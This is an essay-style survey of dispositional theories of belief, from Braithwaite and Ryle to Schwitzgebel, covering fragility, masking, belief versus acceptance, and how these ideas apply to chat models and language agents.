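# Dispositional Theories of Belief from Ryle to Schwitzgebel, Their Main Objections, and Their Application to Language Models

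## What a dispositional theory of belief claims

Dispositional theories of belief hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, reason and perhaps feel in certain ways, whatever goes on inside the believer. R. B. Braithwaite gave an early version in the 1930s. Gilbert Ryle followed in 1949 and Ruth Barcan Marcus in 1990, and Eric Schwitzgebel has defended a version since 2002. Philosophers now also ask what such theories imply about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These programs often behave much as a person would, but their inner workings look little like a brain's. Theories that tie belief to behaviour may well differ from theories that tie it to inner structure on whether these programs have beliefs.

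### Belief and judgment

In everyday English, "I believe so" hints at doubt, but philosophers use "believe" for whatever a person takes to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives ordinary examples, such as believing that one has a head or that there is a coffee mug on the desk. Most philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, meaning a stance towards a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. If one person hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, another doubts it and a third believes it, they have different attitudes towards the same proposition. By convention, the letter P stands for any proposition.

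Having a belief differs from thinking about it. Harry, in the encyclopedia's example, finds plaid ties hideous, but the thought rarely crosses his mind. When it does, he makes a judgment, which philosophers also call an occurrent belief. The rest of the time he has the belief only "dispositionally". This label misleads people, because one can accept it and still reject every dispositional theory. For example, someone who thinks beliefs are items in a memory store will say that Harry's opinion of plaid stays there until he retrieves it. A strict dispositionalist, who thinks believing is a standing condition of a person, has to make the odder claim that Harry's passing thought is an event that shows his belief and is not itself a belief.

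### Fragile glass

A disposition is a tendency to do or undergo something in certain conditions. A fragile glass, for example, tends to break when something strikes it. The blow is the disposition's stimulus, and the breaking is its manifestation. The glass also has a molecular structure that, together with the blow, causes it to break. *The Metaphysics of Dispositions* (McKitrick, 1999) calls this the disposition's "causal basis". Different fragile things can have different causal bases, and a glass can be fragile even if it never breaks.

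In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) rejects a simple definition of dispositions, on which a thing is disposed to give response *r* to stimulus *s* if and only if it would give *r* if it underwent *s*. He wrote that "all of us used to think" something of the kind. In his counterexample, a sorcerer is fond of a certain fragile glass and stands ready to cast a spell that would instantly make it tough if anything struck it. The glass would not break if struck, but it is as fragile as the other glasses from the same production line because it is an exact duplicate of them.

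Packing material poses a more ordinary problem for the definition. A well-packed glass would survive a blow because the packing blocks the process that leads from blow to breakage, without altering the glass. Philosophers call a disposition masked when it is present but prevented from showing. *On Dispositional Masks* adds that a glass in bubble wrap has a masked disposition even if nobody ever drops it. People's dispositions can be masked too. A juror who thinks the defendant is guilty, but has been ordered not to discuss the case, is still disposed to say so even though the order prevents it.

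Lewis's repair was to require an inner property which, *if the thing kept it for long enough*, would join with the stimulus to cause the response. That deals with the sorcerer, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains that it does not seem to deal with the packing, since the packed glass keeps its molecular structure and still does not break. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed instead that a thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the possible cases of C. A fragile glass breaks in enough of the cases in which something hits it, so it still counts as fragile even if bubble wrap or a sorcerer would save it in a few. The proposal also explains how one glass can be more fragile than another. Its weakness is that there are infinitely many possible blows, and nobody has a principled way to measure what proportion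 of them breaks the glass or to say what proportion is suitable.

Some dispositions have more than one kind of trigger and more than one kind of manifestation. Glass, for example, breaks when twisted or shaken as well as when struck. Ryle called such dispositions many-track, in contrast to single-track dispositions, which have one kind of trigger and one kind of manifestation. If belief is a disposition, it surely has very many tracks.

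### The thesis and its rivals

In *Dispositions*, Mumford (1998) states the thesis that anyone who has a belief is "disposed to behave in an appropriate way" when the right circumstances arise. For example, someone who believes that the pharmacy closes at six will say so if a neighbour asks, and will hurry if she is on her way there at twenty to six. If her prescription runs out at seven, she will conclude that she must wait until morning, and if she walks past at eight and sees customers inside, she will look surprised. On this view, she has the belief even if none of this ever happens, as long as it would happen in a suitable range of cases.

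Traditional dispositionalism, the view of Braithwaite and Marcus, counts only dispositions to outward behaviour of this sort. Liberal dispositionalism also counts dispositions to private episodes, such as the woman's dispositions to *feel* surprise as well as show it and to draw the conclusion about tomorrow morning silently. Schwitzgebel's theory is liberal in this sense, and adds that the relevant dispositions are those people are apt to associate with the belief.

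Both versions appeal to philosophers because behaviour seems enough to settle what someone believes when we know nothing else about them. The encyclopedia's entry on belief imagines an alien, Rudolfo, who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. Nobody knows what is in his head, yet it seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points. A critic can reply that we say this only because we assume something belief-like is going on in there, and that we would take it back if we found, for instance, a vast list of canned replies. The thought experiment does not rule out that reply, but it shows that anyone who wants inner structure to be part of what belief *is* has to argue for it.

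Three other theories compete with the dispositional one, and the competition is untidy because they overlap.

- **Representationalism** is the view that believing P requires an inner state with the content P which plays the right role in thought. On Jerry Fodor's version the state is a sentence in a language of thought, available for inference and planning. Most philosophers of mind today accept something in this area.
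- **Interpretationism**, which Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson defended, ties belief to what an interpreter could make of a creature's observable behaviour. To believe P is to behave in a pattern that the ascription of that belief helps to capture.
- **Functionalism** identifies a mental state by its typical causes and effects. Looking at a red shirt in good light tends to cause the belief that the shirt is red, and the belief in turn tends to cause one to say so.

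One can treat a dispositionalist as a functionalist who defines belief only by its effects, not its causes. This description does not fit Ryle, who denied that a disposition causes its manifestations. Functionalism is also compatible with representationalism, and Fodor held both.

### What a language model is disposed to do

A large language model is a program that generates continuations of text. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes it more exactly as a model of the statistical distribution of tokens in human language, in the form of a large artificial neural network. Tokens are words or pieces of words. Training on a vast body of text sets the network's weights, the numerical parameters that determine what it computes. After training, the program receives a prompt, which is the text so far, and the network computes the probability that each token in its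 vocabulary comes next. The program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The weights do not change during an ordinary conversation.

A network with only this training will continue whatever text it is given, whether a sermon or a recipe. Developers therefore train it further so that it tends to answer as a helpful assistant would, and whoever deploys it usually adds a system prompt, a standing set of instructions placed before the user's words. They can also connect the model to tools and a memory, so that some of its outputs run code, search the web or send messages, and the resulting system is called a language agent.

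Tools may matter a good deal to whether a language model has beliefs. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan advised against taking talk of belief too seriously for simple chatbots, because they cannot check their output against the world. He held that it becomes more legitimate to speak literally of belief as systems gain ways to consult the world, and such tools are now common. Dispositionalists have a further reason to care about tools, because a chatbot without them can show a belief only in text. An agent that has to edit a file can assert that the file is in a particular folder and also rely on that proposition by looking there.

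A language model's dispositions are facts about what it would output across possible prompts. The weights fix a probability for every continuation of every prompt. Roughly, a model is disposed to treat Canberra as the capital of Australia if it gives high probability to continuations that fit this, over a suitable proportion of the prompts where it matters, such as a quiz question, the same question in French, or a request to plan a trip to the Australian parliament. Manley and Wasserman's account suits this case unusually well, because an experimenter can test a model, unlike a person or a glass, on the same prompt a thousand times with nothing carried over between trials, and count how often the output fits.

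The account still relies on the awkward word "proportion". The possible prompts include "Pretend that you are a confused tourist", and it is unclear how much weight such prompts deserve. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, argue that research on whether models have states like beliefs should rest on severe tests of behaviour across many realistic contexts, supported by inspection of the network's internals. Limiting the tests to realistic contexts helps narrow down which prompts are suitable, but researchers must still judge which contexts are realistic.

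Masking also has clear and unclear cases. Suppose a separate filter deletes every answer that mentions Canberra. The model's disposition is intact, and the filter masks it as packing masks a glass's fragility. Suppose instead that the system prompt contains an instruction never to mention Canberra. The instruction is a mask if we are ascribing dispositions to the trained model alone, but if we are ascribing them to the model together with its prompt, the instruction is part of the thing we are describing.

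### Which thing would be the believer

A dispositional theory of belief is an account of what a thing must be like in order to believe, and it leaves open which things to consider. When a glass breaks, it is obvious which object is fragile, but a language model involves several candidate believers. A single set of weights serves huge numbers of conversations at once, on machines in several places, and can produce text in almost any voice.

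The philosopher David Chalmers takes up the choice in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). He first sets aside whether models really believe anything and speaks instead of quasi-beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief that P if its behaviour is interpretable as that of something that believes P. Chalmers calls quasi-beliefs "cheap" and says that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat has some (quoted in Congdon 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*). The prefix leaves open whether these are real beliefs. An interpretationist would drop it, and a traditional dispositionalist would come close to doing so. Everyone else can use the term and still ask what has the quasi-beliefs.

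**The trained model.** In its favour, the set of weights lasts from one conversation to the next, which explains why the answer about Canberra is the same in all of them. Chalmers nonetheless rejects this candidate. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report his three reasons: the model is an abstract object, it does not change during a conversation as a believer who is learning would, and when it runs it behaves wildly differently in different contexts. The last reason is the one that should trouble a dispositionalist, because someone who asserted P to half her acquaintances and denied it to the rest, with equal conviction, would not clearly believe either P or its negation. How serious this problem is depends on the proposition. Congdon allows that some preferences seem to hold across a family of models, such as the support for animal welfare in Anthropic's Claude models,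 but thinks they are few.

Turning from the abstract model to the hardware that runs it does not help, because one processor handles many conversations in parallel, and a single conversation may run on processors in New York, Texas and California on successive turns.

Another candidate for having beliefs is **the model under a prompt**, meaning the model as it runs in a single conversation, on whatever machines. Users seem to interact with something like this. If a user mentions a nut allergy and the model later leaves the almonds out of a recipe, something other than the fixed weights has picked up that information and relied on it. It can be a single thing even if its processing moves between machines. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* reports Chalmers's comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which is a real virtual object even though it runs on hardware around the world.

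Services sometimes switch models mid-conversation, so Chalmers prefers what he calls a thread, a series of instances that each inherit the conversation from the one before. Beckmann and Butlin disagree and conclude that a switch brings in a new mind. While a model runs, it stores intermediate results for every token it has processed and draws on them later. A new model cannot use the old model's store and has to process the transcript afresh. They describe a Claude model that had to rhyme with "grab it" and had internally settled on "rabbit" before starting the line. A replacement that took over after two words might well end on "habit". The philosopher Jonathan Birch departs further from Chalmers and holds that even without a switch, the steps of a conversation are too loosely connected to make up one lasting subject. To a dispositionalist, these inner connections matter less in themselves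 than through their effects on the model's output. She should worry more that users can talk a model out of its usual manner halfway through a conversation, after which it asserts things it had denied a page earlier.

In 2022 and 2023 several writers, including Shanahan and his co-authors, suggested that a language model is best thought of as playing roles. It can play a physician or a villain as the text requires, and Shanahan describes it as playing a distribution of characters at once rather than a single fixed one. According to Dung and Thormann (2026), the many versions of this view agree that words for a character's beliefs and aims are useful for describing the output, but that the model itself does not have such states. Congdon uses a version of this view against Chalmers. He argues that when a model is told to act as a villain, its quasi-beliefs "invert instantly", which looks more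 like predicting what a villain would say than changing its mind.

Comparing a language model to an actor partly helps the dispositionalist. An actor who plays a flat-earther will say on stage that the earth is flat, then fly home from Sydney by way of Santiago. His wider dispositions show that he doesn't believe his lines. A language model sometimes also shows relevant behaviour outside its role. Beckmann and Butlin cite work in which the helpful assistant, playing Voldemort, still refused harmful requests, whereas a model that researchers had pushed more deeply into the part complied. On such grounds they distinguish shallow roles from personas, which are stable profiles of dispositions that recur across conversations. The assistant is the clearest example of a persona. If they are right, the early objection that characters are too fleeting and too numerous to be believers is weaker for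 at least a few characters. The difficulty is that one conversation may then contain two believers in succession, the second of which has full access from the start to what the first was told.

It hardly matters whether we attribute a belief about the capital of Australia to the weights, the conversation or the assistant, because their dispositions will nearly always match. Their dispositions differ on questions about the model itself and about what is good, where a change of prompt or persona can reverse the answer. On those questions, "Claude believes that P" has no clear truth value until the speaker says what "Claude" refers to.

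## Ryle on belief as a tendency shown in many ways

Ryle (1949) gives the best-known dispositional account of belief in a few pages of *The Concept of Mind*, a book about the mind in general. He did not set out to give new information about minds, because he thought that teachers, magistrates and novelists already know how to tell whether someone is vain, careful or convinced of something, and that philosophers had misdescribed what these people know.

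### The argument against hidden episodes

Ryle opposed a picture of the mind that he traced to Descartes and called "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine". On this picture, each person has a body that anyone can observe and a mind that only they can observe. Saying that someone believes something would then report an episode in their private stream of consciousness, or a tendency for such episodes to occur, and such episodes would cause the body's intelligent behavior. One of Ryle's objections was that, if this were true, nobody could ever be sure what anyone else believed, yet people successfully work this out every day.

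He thought the picture rested on a "category-mistake". A visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories, then asks where the university is, wrongly expecting one more thing of the same kind. Ryle thought it a similar mistake to look for a person's mind behind everything she says and does. Place (1999) points out in *Ryle's Behaviorism* that Ryle never worked out what a category is and had lost confidence in the term by 1954.

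Ryle had a better argument that does not rely on categories. He argued against the idea that an action is intelligent only if the agent first considers some rule or truth and then applies it, so that a chef must recite the recipe to himself before he can cook. But considering a rule can itself be done sensibly or stupidly. A man about to rescue a swimmer has to think of a relevant rule and then see how it applies to this swimmer in this sea. If a sensible action always got its good sense from an earlier act of thought, that act would need a still earlier one, and so on forever. So some intelligent actions are not preceded by such a thought. A clown who trips on purpose, for example, is doing one thing skilfully, and the audience admires the visible tumble.

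The regress arises only if the inner steps must themselves be intelligent. A pocket calculator gets its sums right through steps that require no intelligence, and brains might work in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* replies on his behalf that hidden computations raise the same problem as hidden thoughts, since most of us have no access to either and yet ascribe beliefs competently. This is a good reason to think that we can ascribe beliefs without knowing about the underlying mechanisms, but a weaker reason to think that those mechanisms make no difference to whether the ascriptions are true.

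### One track or many

Ryle replaced hidden episodes with dispositions, and he warned against taking the simplest ones as models. Brittleness and a pipe-smoking habit are his examples of single-track dispositions, which show themselves in only one way. A hard object, by contrast, resists bending, makes a sharp sound when tapped, hurts anyone who walks into it and makes balls bounce. Human character shows itself in even more ways. Jane Austen had to show her heroine's particular kind of pride through actions, words, thoughts and feelings in many situations, because no single reaction amounts to it.

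Belief is many-track in the same way, and Ryle thought that overlooking this leads people back to the idea of a ghost in the machine. They notice that "believe" is a dispositional word and expect it to have one characteristic activity, as "smoker" has smoking. Because they never see a believer doing this activity, they conclude that it happens in private. Ryle joked that, by the same reasoning, solicitors must do their real "solicitoring" behind locked doors, since we only see them draft wills, defend clients and witness signatures.

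So no single performance is essential to a belief. Someone who draws the right inferences, imagines the right things and plans the right voyages believes that the earth is round, even if he never says to himself "the earth is round". A single performance is not enough either. Ryle describes a skater who insists that the ice will bear his weight, but keeps to the edge of the pond and calls his children away from the middle. His conduct shows that he has doubts, whatever he tells others or himself.

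There are endlessly many relevant performances, but an observer does not have to check them all to tell whether someone has a belief. Ryle compares the observer to a teacher finding out whether a boy can do long division. One correct answer would not quite satisfy her, but twenty would, as long as the problems were varied and new to him.

### Licences to infer

Ryle holds that a disposition is not a hidden event, and that when we ascribe one we are mostly issuing an "inference-ticket" rather than reporting a fact. A scientific law works like a season ticket, which entitles its holder to move from one factual statement to another. "John Doe knows French" is a similar ticket, but it applies to only one man. If we accept that statement and learn that he has read a telegram in French, we may conclude that he understood it. We may also use the statement to explain something he did last week.

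Some people feel that a hidden fact about John Doe must make the ticket valid. Ryle compares them to someone who thinks invisible rails must run from an argument's premises to its conclusion. We would know about such rails only because the inferences work, so the rails could not give us any more right to draw those inferences.

Dennett, a former student of Ryle's, illustrates this in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* with an imagined bank customer who goes overdrawn and concludes that the bank is storing "anti-cash" in a box with his name on it. In fact, the bank has a many-track disposition to honour his payments up to a certain amount, charge him at a certain rate and release banknotes from its machines. He can know everything worth knowing about his balance without knowing how the bank keeps track of it. Dennett adds that a bank can spell out its dispositions towards a customer in full,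 but that Ryle was right not to attempt this for wit or vanity.

Few philosophers have followed Ryle in denying that dispositional statements report facts. Place thinks Ryle's lasting contribution was the more modest point that such statements imply something about what would happen in certain conditions, and he says nobody has seriously challenged it. But Lewis's fragile glass, which a sorcerer would stop from breaking if it were struck, looks like a serious challenge. It is less of a problem for Ryle than it might be, because he never expected the inferences to work every time. We still say that John Doe knows French even if he fails to respond when he is drunk, asleep or in a panic, and we expect only that he will usually manage ordinary tasks. This is close to Manley and Wasserman's much later proposal that something with a disposition would respond in a suitable proportion of cases.

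### Believing and knowing

Ryle distinguishes two kinds of dispositions, capacities and tendencies. Saying that a dog can howl means that we should not count on its silence, while saying that it tends to howl when the moon shines means that it probably will howl then. He classes "know" as a capacity verb because knowing something means being equipped to get it right. "Believe" is a tendency verb and does not suggest that the believer gets anything right.

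Ryle's evidence comes from ordinary usage. We can call beliefs, like habits and loyalties, obstinate, fanatical or childlike, but we can't describe knowledge that way. We ask *how* someone knows a thing but *why* he believes it. We call someone who pretends to have a skill a charlatan, and someone who pretends to have a motive or habit a hypocrite. Still, a man who believes the ice is thin and a man who knows it is thin behave alike on the ice, though they would answer differently if asked how they found out.

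Place complains that Ryle failed to explain the difference between capacities and tendencies. Ryle's explanation is rough, but it is clear enough to be useful with language models. Suppose a model correctly answers a quiz question about how thick ice must be to hold a person, then plans a school trip that sends the class across a pond where the ice is much too thin. The quiz answer shows a capacity, but the trip plan, if it is typical, shows that the model lacks the matching tendency. On Ryle's classification, a high quiz score is therefore better evidence that a model knows things than that it believes them. This is awkward, because most philosophers hold that nobody can know something without believing it. Ryle avoids the problem for people by saying that someone who knows the ice is thin, *and cares whether it is*, will act much as a believer does. It is harder to assume that a model cares.

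### The thin ice and the gardener

Ryle's fullest description of a belief is of believing that the ice is dangerously thin. Someone who believes this is ready to tell himself and others so without hesitation, to agree with people who say the ice is thin, and to object when they say it isn't. He also draws conclusions from it, for instance that the afternoon's hockey match is off.

Ryle calls these "theoretical moves", but he does not think belief is purely intellectual. The believer also tends to skate warily, warn other skaters, dwell in imagination on what might go wrong, and shudder. The tendency covers practical and imaginative moves, and certain feelings, as much as assertions.

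Ryle needs to explain why such different responses all belong to one belief. He says that they hang on "a common propositional hook". A proper description of each would include the phrase "thin ice", since the man warns people about thin ice, shudders at the thought of thin ice and skates as people do on thin ice.

Elsewhere in the book he describes a gardener who expects rain all afternoon. The gardener leaves the watering-can in the shed, keeps his coat handy and plants out more seedlings. An objector says that he must be thinking about rain the whole time, or he would not do these things. Ryle asks the objector to name the moments at which the gardener told himself that it would rain, and to say whether he stopped expecting rain in between. Obviously he did not. He made the occasional forecast for the same reason that he kept his coat nearby, which is that he was expecting rain all along.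 (Peter Geach soon objected that the gardener's conduct also depends on what he wants.)

### The dispute over the label "behaviourist"

Ryle predicted that readers would call his book behaviourist, and said this would do no harm. Shelley Park finds that the behaviourist reading is the most common, but has also collected readings of him as a pragmatist, a functionalist, a phenomenologist and even a dualist.

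In philosophy, a behaviourist is usually someone who holds that any statement about a mental state can be translated, without loss, into statements about outward behaviour. Ryle's thin-ice list fits this view badly, because it includes dwelling on a disaster, which a man can do while sitting perfectly still, and feelings, which are not outward behaviour. The list also has no end, so nobody could complete the translation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes much the same case and concludes that Ryle was not a behaviourist in this sense. Schwitzgebel agrees in *Why I Evince No Worry about Super-Spartans* (2017), and adds that the last section of Ryle's book is a critique of behaviourism. That is about half right, since the section rejects the early behaviourists' view of people as mechanisms but also credits their method with revolutionary importance for psychology.

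Place defends the label by giving it another meaning. He distinguishes the American behaviorism of the laboratory from a British behaviourism, with a "u", that came from the philosophy of language. The British kind holds that children learn words from examples that adults can point to, and therefore that mental words mainly serve to describe and explain what other people visibly say and do. Ryle did think something like this. Place also says that Ryle was embarrassed by the private events he had to admit, such as tingles, tunes in the head and silent arithmetic, and did his best to play them down.

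Both sides can be right, since they use the word differently. Ryle's view of belief is closer to liberal than to traditional dispositionalism, because his list includes feelings and imaginings. But he also insists that it makes no theoretical difference whether someone does a sum silently or on paper, which matters when we ask whether a machine that works in text has beliefs.

### The thin-ice list applied to language models

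Suppose a parent tells a chat model, a language model that can only reply in text, that the village pond has three centimetres of ice and that the children want to skate after school. Suppose also that the village has put a language agent in charge of the pond, and that it can read a thickness sensor, control the gate, take bookings and send messages. In both cases, we treat the model as it runs in this one conversation or task as the candidate believer. The table shows what a competent system of each kind could do.

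| Item on Ryle's list | Chat model | Language agent |
|---|---|---|
| Telling | Has it | Has it |
| Agreeing | Has it | Has it |
| Objecting | Has it, if it holds out against an insistent user | Has it, on the same condition |
| Inferring | Has it, in writing | Has it, and can act on the conclusion |
| Warning | Has it, but can warn only the user | Has it, and can warn anyone it can message |
| Acting warily | Only in words | Has it, through its tools |
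| Imagining disasters | Only in words, mostly on request | Much the same |
| Shuddering | Only in words | Only in words |

Critics often compare language models to parrots, and Ryle also uses a parrot as an example. A parrot might make the same remark as a witty person, but we wouldn't credit it with a sense of humour. For Ryle, the difference lies in what else the speaker is able and inclined to do, not in a secret act that accompanies the person's remark. A chat model can repeat its warning in French, simplify it for a five-year-old and say what would make the pond safe, so it differs from the parrot in the respect that Ryle cared about.

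Telling, agreeing, objecting and warning consist largely of words, so a system that does these things in words really does them. Running the same prompt repeatedly can even show how "unhesitant" a model is. Models can also make inferences in words, since many write out their working before they answer, and for Ryle reasoning on paper is as much reasoning as silent reasoning is.

Two things complicate the use of a model's words as evidence of belief. First, agreement alone is weak evidence, because a model that agrees with one parent that the ice is thin and with the next that it is thick shows only a tendency to agree. Second, Ryle's best evidence about people is their unstudied talk, which is what they say before weighing their words. A chat model's helpful manner comes from training, so it is hard to say which of its remarks, if any, are unstudied. Unprompted warnings are perhaps the closest.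 If a parent asks only what the children should wear, and the model replies that they should stay off the pond, it has shown a tendency to warn as well as an ability to answer questions.

The two systems differ most in acting warily. A chat model can give advice on careful skating, but nothing about the model as it is seems to settle whether it would skate warily if it had legs. The agent can keep the gate shut, cancel the four o'clock booking and ask for a second measurement before it lets anyone drive a resurfacing machine onto the pond. Like the gardener, it might do all this without producing the sentence "the ice is thin".

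We can also use this track to check the others. Ryle's nervous skater gave himself away by acting in a way that did not fit his words. If the agent announces that the pond is safe but keeps the gate locked, we have a reason to doubt the announcement. A chat model has no conduct apart from its talk, so we can check what it says only against other things it says.

The last two items are the weakest for both systems. A chat model can write a vivid account of a child falling through the ice, and Ryle would not mind that the scene is written down rather than pictured in the mind. But dwelling on a disaster means returning to it unprompted, and a chat model produces nothing between messages. An agent that runs all winter might come closer, for example by repeatedly planning for accidents. Either system can write "I shudder to think", but human writers use that phrase often, so a model trained on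 their text would produce it whether or not it felt anything. Whether models have conscious feelings is a further question.

### Whether the hook can hold a list with gaps

Ryle's account of belief does not require any particular action or feeling, and people do lack some of those that usually go with a belief. A rescue diver with twenty years' experience can believe that the ice is thin without shuddering, and a man watching the pond from his hospital bed can believe it without skating warily, since he will not skate at all.

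A phrase such as "thin ice" can occur in a description of what almost anything does, including things that have no beliefs. A wooden sign that reads "Danger: thin ice" warns skaters about thin ice, but nobody thinks the sign believes anything. The phrase identifies what a set of dispositions is about, but not whether there are enough of them to make a belief.

One difference between the diver and the sign is that the diver's dispositions change together. If she learns that the ice is now thirty centimetres thick, she stops warning people, disagrees with anyone who still calls it thin and gives up the conclusions she had drawn, whereas the sign carries the same warning even in July. Ryle does not make this a condition of belief, but it fits his account of inference-tickets, because a ticket that covered the diver's warnings but not her objections would be little use. Experimenters can test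 a model for the same pattern by changing the figure in the prompt from three centimetres to thirty and checking whether its assertions, objections, inferences and warnings all change to match. If the model now calls the ice thick but still tells parents to keep their children away from thin ice, there is no single belief about the ice to attribute to it.

Even if a chat model passes, its gaps are unlike the diver's. She does not shudder at thin ice, but she shudders at other things, and her other beliefs show in her conduct as well as her talk. The chat model lacks the practical and emotional dispositions that would normally go with any belief we might ascribe to it. Ryle's allowances for people who are drunk or asleep do not cover this, because they excuse the temporary failure of something that is normally there. Ascribing a belief to the chat model still lets us make predictions, but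 fewer of them. "The model believes that the ice is thin" entitles us to predict what it will say about hockey matches and school trips, but not that it will flinch, so a listener who takes the sentence in its usual sense will expect too much.

The same listener would be wrong about the agent much less often. She would be right to expect a locked gate, a cancelled booking and a message to the school, and would be misled mainly about the feelings.

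## Braithwaite on belief as readiness to act as if something is true

Ryle described belief as an open-ended list of dispositions. Earlier, in the 1930s, the Cambridge philosopher of science R. B. Braithwaite had defined believing a proposition as having it in mind and being disposed to act as if it were true. This definition makes action decisive, so an agent that can lock a gate seems a better candidate for belief than a chat model that can only warn people about the ice. The definition is also short enough to test easily, and philosophers have found several cases that it does not fit.

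### Bain and Peirce

David Hume treated belief as an especially vivid idea, so that believing something differs from imagining it in how the thought feels. The Scottish psychologist Alexander Bain instead tied belief to the will, and wrote in 1859 that "belief has no meaning except in reference to our actions". Charles Sanders Peirce adopted Bain's definition and called pragmatism, the philosophy he founded, "scarce more than a corollary" of it, as Engel recounts in *Belief as a Disposition to Act* (2005).

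Peirce called belief a habit, and thought that a habit consists in what someone *would* do as well as what they have done. He added that the habit also affects what someone imagines. Someone who believes that fire is dangerous will imagine herself jumping back when she imagines a fire breaking out beside her, and this rehearsal will affect what she does in a real fire. In 1904 he defined believing a proposition as a habit of acting in ways that will bring about what one wants only if the proposition is true. Braithwaite also defined belief in terms of action, what the believer wants, and the truth of the proposition.

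### The two halves of the definition

In "The Nature of Believing" (1932–33), Braithwaite analysed "I believe p" as the conjunction of "I entertain p" and "I have a disposition to act as if p were true". To entertain a proposition is to think of it, whether or not one accepts it. Braithwaite held that a man has the same thought whether he believes that strawberries give him indigestion or merely imagines it. If he believes it, he is also disposed to act as if it were true, and in Braithwaite's view belief requires no further mental act of assent.

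The Oxford philosopher H. H. Price, in *The Dispositional Analysis*, a lecture in his 1969 book *Belief*, explains why Braithwaite requires a believer to entertain the proposition. For centuries people who ate plenty of fruit acted as if a diet rich in vitamins were good for them, but they did not believe that it was, because nobody yet had the concept of a vitamin. Price thinks that having entertained the proposition at some time meets the requirement, so a person can go on believing it while thinking about something else.

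Action depends on what the agent wants, and Braithwaite accounted for this in the second half of his definition by referring to the agent's "needs". A man who believes that strawberries give him indigestion will refuse them if he needs to preserve his health, but accept them if for some reason he needs to have indigestion. Needs include instinctive tendencies he may be unaware of. Anthony O'Hear (1970), in the doctoral thesis *Belief*, objects that a man may know that strawberries upset him, want to stay healthy, and eat them anyway because they are delicious. Braithwaite therefore has to say that the man will refuse them unless a stronger need overrules his need to preserve his health, and a complete definition would require many more provisos of this kind.

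The definition also has an odd consequence for self-knowledge. According to Braithwaite, I find out what I believe by inferring it from my past behaviour, by imagining myself in a relevant situation, or by consulting my feelings. But if someone asks me whether I believe it will rain, I normally answer by looking at the sky.

### Inner causes

One might object that the same thought cannot lead one man to act and not another, so the believer's thought must differ from the dreamer's. Braithwaite replied that this assumes that different effects always have different causes, which may be false. Even if it is true, he said, the difference may lie in the rest of the man's state and not in his thought. He could therefore allow that something inside a believer explains his behaviour, while denying that it is a special act of believing. O'Hear, following the philosopher David Armstrong, thinks Braithwaite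 needed to *require* an inner basis. Otherwise nothing about the two men as they sit idle would explain why only one would refuse the strawberries.

Braithwaite returned to the subject in "Belief and Action" (1946), where he replaced needs with "springs of action". These include the desires, motives and drives a believer has when an occasion to act arises, and Braithwaite took them to be inner states that help to cause behaviour. Ryle avoided such inner causes. He held that a motive was itself a disposition, so explaining a boast by the speaker's vanity is like explaining why a pane broke by saying it was brittle. Braithwaite's view makes it easier to say how a belief and a desire together produce an action, because each contributes to the causal explanation.

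On O'Hear's reading, the later paper also gives action a more modest role. In the 1930s Braithwaite made the disposition to act part of what "believe" means, so someone without it cannot have the belief. In 1946 he made it a test of whether someone's belief is sincere. This is easier to defend, but it leaves open what the person is sincere about.

### Actors, gamblers and lawyers

An actor whose character suspects poison pushes away his glass of wine. He has in mind the thought that the wine is poisoned and behaves as if it were true, but he does not believe it. Braithwaite accepted that pretence is an exception. He might have made more use of his own strawberry example, in which the believer's behaviour changes when his needs change. The actor's behaviour matches the belief only while he needs to play the scene. If he really wanted to make himself ill, he would not expect the stage wine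 to help.

Gambling is a harder case. Price recalls an Oxford teacher who bet on a horse because its name was Aristotle. He knew that the name had no bearing on the race, and he neither believed nor disbelieved that the horse would win. One reply is that the bet does not count because it was not serious, but Price suspects that "acting seriously" just means acting on one's beliefs, which would make the definition circular. A better reply is that, apart from betting, the teacher was hardly disposed to act as if the horse would win. He presumably would not have borrowed money against his winnings, as someone convinced that it would win might have done.

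A defence lawyer who privately thinks her client is guilty may still reason for months from the premise that he is innocent, and on that basis look for other suspects, choose witnesses and plan her questions. Philosophers call this acceptance, which means adopting a proposition as a premise for some purpose, whether or not one believes it. Peirce had something similar in mind when he wrote that scientists doing pure science merely list the premises they propose to use, and that belief in the full sense has no place there. The lawyer's real opinion would show outside the case, for instance in her response if her client asked to look after her children.

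This suggests revising the definition so that a believer acts as if the proposition were true *whatever her purpose*, while someone who merely accepts it does so only for some purposes. But people do not act on all their beliefs for every purpose either. O'Hear cites the philosopher Isaac Levi's example of physicians who believed that a contraceptive pill was safe, but supported suspending its use until someone had examined the evidence further. They had enough evidence to believe it was safe, but not enough to risk their patients' health. A hunter may likewise be convinced that the shape in the undergrowth is a bear, but hold his fire in case it is a man. The revised definition must therefore allow for the consequences of being wrong, and the difference between a lawyer's premise and a cautious doctor's belief becomes one of degree.

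Emotion can also prevent someone from acting on a belief. Price describes a man who believes that a mixture of coal gas and air is explosive, smells gas in his cellar, panics and strikes a match. Price thinks it is at least as reasonable to say that fear prevented the belief from showing itself as to say that the man never really believed it. On that reading, the belief is a masked disposition, like the fragility of a well-packed glass.

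### Price's complaint about inference

Price believed that a land-bridge once joined Britain to the Continent, but he never had occasion to act on this belief. A palaeontologist might act on it by dredging for fossils off Dover, but most people never do. Braithwaite's definition allows for such beliefs, because a person can have a disposition without ever showing it. Price objects that if only deeds count as evidence of belief, neither the believer nor anyone else could ever find out that he has these beliefs, yet we are quite sure that we have many.

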